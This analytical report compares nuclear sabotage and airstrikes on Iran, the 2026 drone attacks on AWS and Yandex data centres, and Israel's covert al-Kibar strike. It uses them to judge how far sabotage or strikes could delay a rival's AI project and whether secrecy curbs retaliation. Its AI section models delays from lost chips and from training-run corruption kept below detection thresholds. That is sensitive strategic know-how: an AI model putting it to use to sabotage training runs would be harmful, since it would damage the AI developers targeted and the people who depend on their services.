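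This finding makes it harder to judge whether bombing works. If states mostly bomb the programmes that frighten them most, the targets may be unusually determined to begin with, and a target that keeps going after an attack might have kept going anyway. Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraq partly avoids this problem because it compares Iraq's plans before and after the raid.

### The strikes of June 2025

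By 2025 Iran was running over a hundred centrifuge cascades and had uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to bomb grade. Israel attacked on 13 June. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the aim was to remove a threat to Israel's survival and that Iran could build a bomb within months. In March, American intelligence chiefs had told Congress that Iran was not building one.

*Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes most of the damage to Israel's 12-day campaign. Israeli aircraft hit the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz, buildings at Isfahan that Iran could have used to turn uranium into weapon parts, and a reactor under construction. Israel also killed more than two dozen military commanders and nuclear scientists. Its commandos attacked air defences with drones launched from smuggled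 trucks and a covert base inside Iran, so even this declared campaign depended on secret preparations.

Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on Fordow and the underground halls at Natanz, while a submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. President Trump announced the attack that night and said it was meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. CSIS judged that no other country could have carried out the mission.

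Iran had been firing missiles at Israel since the first day of the war. On 23 June it also attacked Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs. Trump said that Iran had launched 14, and that the defenders had shot down 13 and let the last one go because it threatened nothing. The Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had landed on the base, where satellite pictures showed damage to a dome housing communications equipment. The attack killed nobody. The United States had already moved most of its aircraft off the base, and Qatar had closed its airspace. Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving "early notice", and press reports said that Iranian officials had warned Qatar.

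Within hours of Iran's reprisal, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. The reprisal let Iran's leaders show their public that they had hit back, but gave the Americans little reason to continue.

### How long the damage would last

The strikes did far more damage to Iran's enrichment programme than Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, and it saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the bombed plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Satellite pictures showed that the strikes also destroyed facilities for converting uranium into a gas for enrichment and for producing uranium metal, and damaged a centrifuge factory (Rauf, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, 2025). Iran would therefore need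 to restore more than its centrifuges to run the whole process again.

Officials nevertheless disagreed about the delay almost as widely as they had about Stuxnet. Trump said the sites were "obliterated". A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the setback at only several months. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed.

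CSIS traces much of the disagreement to people answering different questions. Rebuilding a programme with over a hundred cascades would take a long time and a great deal of money, far more than making one bomb from uranium Iran already had. James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, two independent arms control experts whom CSIS cites, thought Iran could still build a weapon in a year using surviving centrifuges, new ones and an undeclared plant. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, thought most or all of the centrifuges had suffered serious damage, but that Iran could have "a few cascades" running within months.

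A few cascades could be enough because Iran already had highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and destroying the centrifuges could not undo that work. Iran would still have had to make the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and the strikes had also damaged its means of doing that.

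### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran has publicly established where this uranium is. The IAEA's June 2026 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, says Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan. American missiles collapsed the entrances but may not have damaged what was inside. CSIS noted in July 2025 that Iran might already have repaired the tunnels, or might be staging activity there to mislead analysts. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around an entrance. It asked to see the material, and Iran refused.

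The inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them all by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran later let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities, such as the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed procedures for inspecting everything else. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium.

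Monitoring was already incomplete before the strikes. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the IAEA had no reliable count of machines in storage. But until June 2025 inspectors could visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, and they had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60 per cent material. After a year without access, the agency could not state the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile.

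The strikes quickly cut off inspectors' knowledge of one plant. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

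### The war that began in February 2026

By early 2026 Iran was active again at the bombed sites, for unknown purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported on 27 February that satellite pictures showed regular work there, but inspectors could not examine it. Iran and the United States had held indirect talks in Geneva the day before, with Grossi advising on how to verify an agreement.

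On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time hitting targets far beyond the nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The attackers said the operation was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb, but also that they wanted political change in Iran. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that Grossi and the Pentagon itself then played down the preventive argument. Trump had said in June that the nuclear sites were obliterated, which made it harder to justify another attack in February, when he said Iran had restarted its programme.

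The known damage to nuclear sites was smaller than in 2025, partly because less was left to hit. The IAEA saw from satellite pictures that the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz were damaged in early March. Later that month it saw severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the 2025 strikes had also hit. Another attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor of the Bushehr power station.

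Iran retaliated far more heavily than it had at Al Udeid, where it gave warning before firing missiles. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, where some hit data centres, and it blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The scale of the retaliation was probably due more to the killing of Iran's leader and talk of overthrowing its government than to the renewed attack on nuclear sites, so the war is weak evidence of how a country would respond to a strike confined to its nuclear programme. It gives stronger evidence that a government may attack again, with larger aims, if its first strike leaves the problem unsolved.

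After a ceasefire in April, talks failed and the United States imposed a naval blockade. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Two days later Trump said the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026).

The conflict has continued at a lower intensity. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* (2026) reported that Iran considered its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The American blockade had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. Trump argued that the blockade made further military action unnecessary, but also said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government. Three days later, ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi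 says amid stalled peace talks* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks. The Pentagon has put the military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is no closer to being resolved. The IAEA told its board in June that, apart from an inspection at Bushehr early that month, it had been unable to check any declared Iranian facility during the reporting period. Reuters reported that by mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any site bombed in 2025. Iran refuses to surrender its uranium, CBS News reported in *Iran vows not to part with "single particle of enriched nuclear material"* (2026). It has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (2026).

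### Whether the strikes hardened Iran's resolve

Public evidence doesn't show whether the strikes have led Iran to build a bomb in secret, as Braut-Hegghammer feared. Eighteen months after the first attack, there is no public sign that Iran has a weapon. That could mean the damage was severe, that Iran's leaders have not decided to build one, or that they are hiding the work well. The second round of attacks makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it may have wiped out any progress Iran made before February 2026.

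The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the 2025 war, identified a tunnel complex near Natanz, called Pickaxe Mountain, as one possible site for secretly making centrifuges and enriching uranium. It did not report finding enrichment there.

The strikes may also have made it easier for Iran to decide to build a bomb. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and the United States assessed in March 2025 that he had not authorised one. The attackers killed him, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In the terms of the example above, *q* may have risen sharply, though outsiders don't know what the new leader has decided.

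The strikes have also given Iran reasons for caution. CSIS suggested that scientists might refuse to work on a bomb for fear of assassination, and that a government infiltrated by Israeli spies would struggle to recruit people for a secret project. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that being close to a bomb ultimately made Iran less safe. Iran's ability to build one seems to have restrained the United States early in the regional conflict that began in October 2023, but it did not prevent the attacks. Iranian leaders could take this as a reason either to give up the option or to finish a weapon as fast as possible.

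### Bombs compared with sabotage

| | Stuxnet | Strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges lost** | About 1,000 | Nearly 22,000 |
| **American official estimates of delay** | 18 months to two years | Several months, or one to two years |
| **More sceptical outside views** | Little or no delay | A bomb still possible in a year |
| **Inspectors afterwards** | Kept counting centrifuges | No access to the bombed sites |

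The strikes put about 22 times as many centrifuges out of action as Stuxnet, yet the Pentagon's estimate of the delay was about the same as the Obama administration's. The Pentagon's figure also fits Langner's estimate that open destruction at Natanz could have caused a delay of at most two years. This is weaker evidence against bombing than it looks, because Iran was much closer to a bomb in 2025 than in 2010, and delaying a nearly finished project by two years is harder than delaying one in its early stages. Both governments were also judging their own operations.

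The best argument for declared force is that it can produce large effects by a deadline. Stuxnet's sponsors needed more than three years, while Israel and the United States did their damage in 12 days. But CSIS mentions that preparing for the strikes involved more than a decade of studying Fordow and Natanz.

An attacker can also use bombs again after they are known about, whereas Iran knew what to look for once Stuxnet was discovered. CSIS expected Iranian sites to stay vulnerable for years because the attackers had destroyed so much of Iran's air defence. Before the 2025 strikes, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute had predicted that Iran would try to rebuild in small hidden plants or deep underground, and that further covert action and strikes might be necessary for months or years. This suggests that sabotage and bombing are often parts of one campaign rather than alternatives.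 Israel used both against Iraq and against Iran, and the delay that matters is the one the whole campaign achieves.

The loss of inspectors matters most when the attackers plan another strike. Without the inspectors' counts, they have to rely on satellites and spies to learn what the earlier strikes achieved and what to hit next. A programme that has moved underground may be smaller than before but more dangerous, because its enemies know less about it.

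In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This may be partly an excuse, since Iran was restricting inspections well before anyone bombed it. But it leaves the United States and Israel with a difficult choice between continuing to threaten strikes and trying to get the inspectors back by offering Iran some assurance that they won't attack again.

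## What sabotage and strikes can do to an AI project

An AI project is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant because its data centres are too big and use too much power to conceal or bury cheaply. But it is easier to restart, because the owner can copy the weights in advance to places the attacker doesn't know about. The little public evidence on how long a leading developer would take to recover from an attack comes mostly from simple arithmetic, two drone campaigns against commercial data centres in 2026, and a few exercises in which people acted out a US-Chinese AI race.

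### What an attack destroys and what survives

A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, plays roughly the same role in an AI project as enriched uranium did in Iran's nuclear programme. Both preserve work already done, even if the machines that did it are destroyed. A checkpoint is safer because it can be copied and stored in more than one place. If engineers save the weights every six hours and send each copy to another site, a missile strike that destroys the data centre would make them lose at most six hours of training, plus the use of the chips.

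An attack on the data centre after training has finished would not deprive the owner of the model, but it would limit how many copies the owner could run, which matters if the fear is an intelligence recursion. An owner that lost half its chips could run about half as many copies. Research might slow by less than half, though, if the last few thousand copies were adding little.

The buildings and chips are the parts of an AI project most exposed to attack. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. The average data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, and those for leading AI models can be much larger. The original plan for Stargate UAE, a campus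 in the United Arab Emirates, covered ten square miles.

Iran protected its plant at Fordow by building it inside a mountain. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an AI developer could do the same. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Building underground would also not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. If these estimates are right, a state that frightened its rival into building underground would gain several years without attacking anything, unless the rival kept training above ground in the meantime.

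A cheaper way to protect the chips is to spread them over many sites. This works well for separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions or running small experiments, but less well for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow the exchange. The biggest runs are therefore likely to be the easiest to find and hit, at least until developers get better at training across distant sites.

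### Counting the delay

A training run needs a more or less fixed amount of computation. If a share *s* of the chips is lost, the rest must do the remaining work, so the remaining time is multiplied by 1/(1−*s*). A run with 90 days left would need about 101 days if the owner lost 11 per cent of the chips, roughly the share of its centrifuges that Iran probably lost to Stuxnet, and 180 days if the owner lost half.

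This assumes that the surviving chips work as efficiently as before and that the owner never replaces the lost ones, but a rich owner would replace them. If new chips arrive after *R* days, while the run is still going, the project loses *s* × *R* days of work and finishes that much later. For example, an owner who loses half its chips for 60 days finishes 30 days late.

| Share of chips lost | Total days, no replacements | Total days, replacements after 60 days | Total days, replacements after 180 days |
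|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 101 | 97 | 101 |
| 50% | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| 90% | 900 | 144 | 252 |
| 100% | Never finishes | 150 | 270 |

If the owner can't replace destroyed chips, increasing the loss from 50 to 90 per cent delays the run by another 720 days. The increase adds only 24 days if replacements are working after 60 days. When replacements are available, even total destruction delays the run by no more than the time it takes to get them working. An attack therefore causes much more delay if the owner can't buy chips because of export controls or high demand from other buyers.

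An attack also causes less delay if it comes late in the training run. If the run has only ten days left, losing half the chips adds only ten days. The owner may also have other chips to use. A company that trains models on half its chips and serves customers with the rest could lose half its training chips and replace them with chips that serve customers, who would then get slower service. The run might finish nearly on time if the replacement chips were close enough together.

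All of this measures the delay to one training run, which is only part of a project. Researchers whose data centre has been destroyed can still read, write code and plan the next model, but they may have needed the same chips for hundreds of small experiments.

### Corruption that nobody notices

When sabotage corrupts a training run without stopping it, the delay depends on how long the engineers take to notice. They can go back to the last checkpoint from before the tampering, but they lose the work done since. If the tampering began on day 40 of a 90-day run and they found it on day 70, they would go back to day 40 and finish 30 days late. If it began on the first day and they found it only at the end, they would lose all 90 days, the same delay as if they had lost half their chips at the start and never replaced them.

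After a training run is sabotaged, the engineers have to work out which checkpoint is clean and how the intruder got in, or the next attempt may go wrong in the same way. At Natanz, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges when a few failed. Developers who no longer trusted their own computers might lose more time to their precautions than to the damage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the unpredictability of training to hide corruption. David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that developers track a model's performance closely during the main stage of training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end.

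Neither side offers a measurement of how much corruption a developer would miss. Both could be right about different sizes of effect, since a large drop in performance would alarm the engineers and a small one might look like bad luck. But a small drop would cause only a short delay. If a 5 per cent loss of efficiency looked like ordinary trouble, a saboteur who kept below that level would add no more than about five days to a 90-day run. Hidden sabotage could do much more if it led the developers to abandon a good method because they thought it had failed, but a saboteur would find that mistake hard to plan for.

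The closest known precedent is Fast16, malicious software that falsified simulations of high explosives in the 2000s. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, considers it probably American and says in *Fast16 Malware* (2026) that its operators used it against Iran. The security company SentinelOne, which reported on the software in April 2026, noted that victims could have caught the errors by repeating a calculation on a separate system. But the software spread across networks, so a second computer in the same office would probably have given the same wrong answer. SentinelOne's report came about 20 years after the software was created, although victims may have found it much sooner.

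Fast16 shows that a state could corrupt calculations and hide this from the public for a long time. It is less useful as a guide to sabotaging AI, because a developer has no correct version of a new model to compare with the one it has just trained. Engineers can check a simulation of an explosion against a test or an independent calculation. An AI developer could repeat a short stretch of training on separate machines and see whether the results roughly agree, but normal randomness might hide a small difference.

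### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centres

In each of the two 2026 campaigns against data centres, one side in a war attacked commercial facilities that mainly stored data and ran websites and apps. Neither campaign aimed to halt dangerous AI. Both attackers admitted the attacks, so the campaigns are evidence about declared force, not covert sabotage. They are useful here mainly because they show what happens to this kind of building when drones hit it.

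On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases water used to fight fires caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware.

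Cloud companies plan for accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS later said the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand.

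On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, and said it was replacing the damaged equipment. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

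Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack and said they had targeted Amazon because it supported the American military. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened the Stargate UAE campus, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that the project is now under review. If so, the threat may have delayed more AI computing than the drones did, since the campus was meant for AI and the damaged sites mostly ran ordinary services.

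Amazon could absorb the loss because it had data centres on other continents and planned to invest $220 billion in 2026. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in one place. A careful AI developer would keep copies of its checkpoints in more than one place, but it might well have most of its best chips on one site.

### Ukraine's drones and Yandex

The October campaign did more damage to a single company. In late September Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres and internet providers, disrupting service for about 100,000 households. Ukrainian drones then hit three data centres owned by Yandex, often called Russia's Google. They struck Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and a site near Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex said that work at Sasovo had stopped completely, the Kaluga site had lost some of its equipment and the Vladimir site was entirely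 offline (Benson 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

On the day of the first strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists, "We always respond in kind," citing the Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, but he would not give details of the operation (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026). He justified the strike as retaliation and did not mention AI.

Each strike caused outages across the Russian internet. People could not order taxis, make payments or check their email, and banks and shops that stored data with Yandex had trouble. Yandex had prepared for the loss of one of its six large data centres by regularly practising shutting one down and moving its work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. It moved work to other sites after the first strike, but after the third, its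 cloud service went into emergency mode and it advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. It also changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

Spare capacity absorbed much of the loss of the first site but had run out by the third, so the damage didn't rise in proportion to the number of sites hit. The same would probably be true of an AI developer with several data centres, so an attacker who could reach only one might achieve very little.

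By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. It said the remaining 2.84 per cent could not be recovered, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. The lost data could amount to about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's own backup tools lost nothing. Replacing the equipment will take longer. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months. Yandex has withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

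Yandex also trains AI models, which makes the October strikes the nearest thing so far to an attack on an AI project. It has three supercomputers for this work, two of which were at Sasovo. Martin wrote on 16 October that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI, because the supercomputers use American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that none of the three had been damaged. It had moved them all and was setting them up at new sites to continue training language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company told Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), a Russian government newspaper, that it would put them at separate locations.

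Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, and no outsider appears to have checked its account. If that account is true, the strikes cut off millions of people's taxis and payments but didn't destroy the AI hardware. An attacker trying to stop an AI project would want to destroy the hardware without cutting off those services. The difference between Martin's forecast and the company's statement also shows how hard it is to judge a strike's effect from outside, even when the strike is public.

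The undamaged computers still lost time. Sasovo stopped work on 8 October, and Yandex was still installing its machines elsewhere on 26 October, so the two from Sasovo were presumably idle for at least 18 days. Because chips need a building, power and cooling to run, a strike can delay training by weeks without damaging any of them, and by much longer if the owner has nowhere to move them.

The Yandex case is a limited guide to how strikes would affect the leading AI projects. Martin cites a Russian university's estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind American and Chinese work, and he expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. Three small supercomputers are also much easier to move by lorry than a data centre that uses as much power as a city.

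### Slowing a project or stopping it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the "relative ease" of sabotaging a rival's AI project and think the result may be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Abecassis thinks sabotage would impose delays and costs but would probably not stop anyone.

His case depends on how much of a project an attacker can reach. A developer whose training run is tampered with loses some progress and goes back to an earlier checkpoint. Malicious software that broke chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different operators, who could turn off the power once they noticed. He argues that it is also hard to hit enough of the equipment with bombs and missiles, and that such strikes carry serious risks of escalation. He adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have.

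The Stuxnet figure is weaker support than it seems because, according to Langner, the attackers deliberately limited the damage. The June 2025 bombing disabled nearly all of Iran's installed centrifuges, which were in a few known places. Abecassis's point about reach is strong for computing spread over many sites and companies, but weaker for a single enormous training run in one known location.

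Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, though he says this is "obviously a limited sample".

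The games are useful evidence of what people in those roles might try, but much weaker evidence of what sabotage would achieve, because the organisers or the rules decide how much damage an attack does. If the organisers assumed that developers recover quickly, the players would have found that sabotage only delays a project.

The pattern Abecassis describes would also leave the weaker side in much the same position. Suppose one country is 12 months from a dangerous capability and its rival is 18 months away. If sabotage slows both by 20 per cent, they need 15 months and 22.5 months. The first country gets there three months later, which might be valuable if people use the time to make the technology safer. But its lead over its rival grows from six months to seven and a half.

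Whether repeated attacks slow a project or stop it depends on how often they come. If each attack delays the project by *d* days and attacks come every *i* days, the project moves at (*i* − *d*)/*i* of its normal speed. If each attack causes a 30-day delay, the project moves at three-quarters speed when attacks come every 120 days and at half speed when they come every 60. If they come every 30 days, it makes no progress. Abecassis expects something like the first case, while the stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues predict requires the last.

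Covert sabotage seems unlikely to keep up that pace for long, since the saboteur has to find another way in after each discovery. Drones and missiles might sustain it. Ukraine hit three data centres in four days, and replacing the equipment may take six months, so it could attack again long before Yandex finished its repairs. Amazon's sites in the Gulf were still not fully restored after half a year. An attacker with enough weapons could probably keep any data centre out of use for as long as it was willing to go on bombing, provided it could find the site. To stop the whole project, it would also have to find where the owner had moved its chips.

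## Whether secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation

Secrecy probably makes an open military reprisal less likely, but it doesn't prevent retaliation. Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007 without claiming responsibility. Iran never used military force over Stuxnet, but American officials blame it for large cyberattacks that followed, and in 2021 it responded to an unclaimed explosion at Natanz by enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In experiments, a denial by the accused state reduces public support for retaliation, though by much less when the evidence of guilt is strong.

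### How silence can keep a conflict small

The political scientist Austin Carson has the most developed theory of why secrecy might help. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he examines why governments hide military interventions that their enemies are bound to detect, and why those enemies then help to hide them. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots fought American ones over North Korea. The US government kept the Soviet role secret for decades, although by early 1952 American intelligence was reporting as many as 30,000 Russians in the war and more than 150 aircraft flown by them (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*).

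Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to stop the war from spreading, and secrecy reduced two dangers. One was public anger, because Americans who learned that Russians were shooting down their airmen might have demanded an attack on the Soviet Union. The other was misunderstanding, because rivals tend to assume the worst about each other, and an open intervention could have looked like the start of a general war.

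According to the theory, an attacker that doesn't admit to sabotage puts less pressure on the victim's leaders to retaliate. The leaders usually work out who did it, but their public can't be sure, so fewer people demand revenge. The leaders can call the damage an accident or say they are still investigating, and nobody can accuse them of backing down. They also take the attacker's silence as a sign that it doesn't want a wider fight, and if they don't want one either, they stay quiet too. This can work even when the secret is badly kept, because official acknowledgement puts leaders under more pressure than knowledge of who did it.

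Carson's theory correctly accounted for both the decision and the reasons behind it in 12 of the 16 interventions he examined from four wars, according to a review in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). But he designed the theory for wars and crises already under way, and a state might sabotage an AI project in peacetime.

The theory also assumes that both sides fear a large war more than they fear losing what they are fighting over. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, points out that the great powers fought in secret in places they could accept losing, such as Korea. He doubts they would show the same restraint in an American-Chinese war over Taiwan. If leaders came to believe that AI would decide which country dominates the world, the stakes in sabotaging a rival's AI project would be closer to those in Taiwan than to those in Korea.

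Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, thinks secrecy is riskier for democratic leaders than Carson acknowledges. Voters who want a firm response may think a leader who acts in secret is doing nothing, and may feel deceived if the story leaks. A president who hid a foreign attack on an American AI company would run the same risks.

### Israel's silent strike on al-Kibar

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, copied about three dozen photographs from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The photographs showed the inside of a plutonium reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. For *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what followed. President Bush declined to bomb the reactor because his intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of a wider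 weapons programme. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, then decided that Israel would bomb it.

The Israelis planned the attack around how Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was likely to react. He had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, in breach of Syria's obligations, so he had reasons to keep the matter quiet. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if Israel left him what officials called a "zone of denial". Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on 'Syrian nuclear reactor' site* reports that the briefing before the mission said nobody should attribute the strike to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Olmert's government didn't rely entirely on secrecy, and the military also prepared for war.

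Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight on 6 September, killing at least ten workers. Syria's news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some ammunition in empty desert and harmed nobody. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that it had bombed nothing.

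To preserve the denial, Israel urged Egypt and Jordan to say nothing in public. It asked the same of Washington, where Vice President Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role. The secret was still poorly kept. Fuel tanks with Hebrew writing turned up in Turkey and Israel had to apologise, according to *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?*, an analysis from INSS, an Israeli research institute.

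In April 2008, the United States publicly disclosed that Israel had bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor, and released a video of the evidence. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an official said Washington had waited because it feared Syria would "feel great pressure to retaliate" if the news came out. The official thought this risk had receded and hoped disclosure would help get a fuller account of North Korea's nuclear activities. Israel didn't admit to the strike until March 2018. Syria did not retaliate militarily after the bombing, the American disclosure or the Israeli admission.

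Israeli and American officials gave almost exactly Carson's reasons for staying silent, which is good evidence that governments think the way he describes. It is much weaker evidence that silence prevented a war. Assad had avoided fighting Israel in 2006, when his ally Hezbollah was at war with it, and may never have intended to retaliate. Israel openly claimed the bombing of Osirak in 1981, and Iraq, which was fighting Iran at the time, did not retaliate militarily either. INSS thinks ambiguity helped to restrain Syria, but it attributes Assad's failure to respond to the many later Israeli air strikes mainly to the Syrian civil war.

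Assad also had more reason and more ability to hide the attack than most victims would. He had broken the rules, the site was remote, and he controlled the news so well that most Syrians believed him, according to an analyst who was in Damascus at the time. A company with a legal data centre and millions of customers has less reason to hide an attack, although it might not want to alarm its investors, and its government might not want to reveal a weakness. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites and amateur investigators have also made covert operations harder to hide since 2007. China's government could perhaps pass off a wrecked data centre as an accident, but an American government would find that much harder.

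### How Iran answered sabotage

Iran did respond to covert attacks. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers flooded the websites of 46 American financial companies with junk traffic and locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their online accounts. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the campaign and accused them of working on behalf of Iran's government. In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran for that attack too.

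Analysts at the US National Security Agency wrote in a leaked 2013 memo that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The Aramco attack is less clearly linked to Stuxnet. Shamoon, the malware used against Aramco, more closely resembles an April 2012 attack that wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry. Iran was also under heavy sanctions, which gave it another motive for attacking both the banks and Aramco.

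These responses were costly, but they killed nobody and Iran didn't claim them. Carson's theory fits that restraint fairly well. However, Saudi Arabia was hit despite having no known part in Stuxnet, so an attacker's partners may suffer retaliation for an operation they knew nothing about.

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Officials soon said they knew the cause but would not reveal it yet, for security reasons. They did not call it sabotage until August. Iran's main visible response was to announce a replacement workshop inside the nearby mountains.

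Iran reacted more sharply after an explosion on 11 April 2021 cut the power to the underground enrichment halls. Israel did not officially claim responsibility, but Israeli media quickly reported that the Mossad had carried out the attack. Iran's foreign minister blamed Israel and promised revenge. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from 20, and President Hassan Rouhani presented this as a response to the attack.

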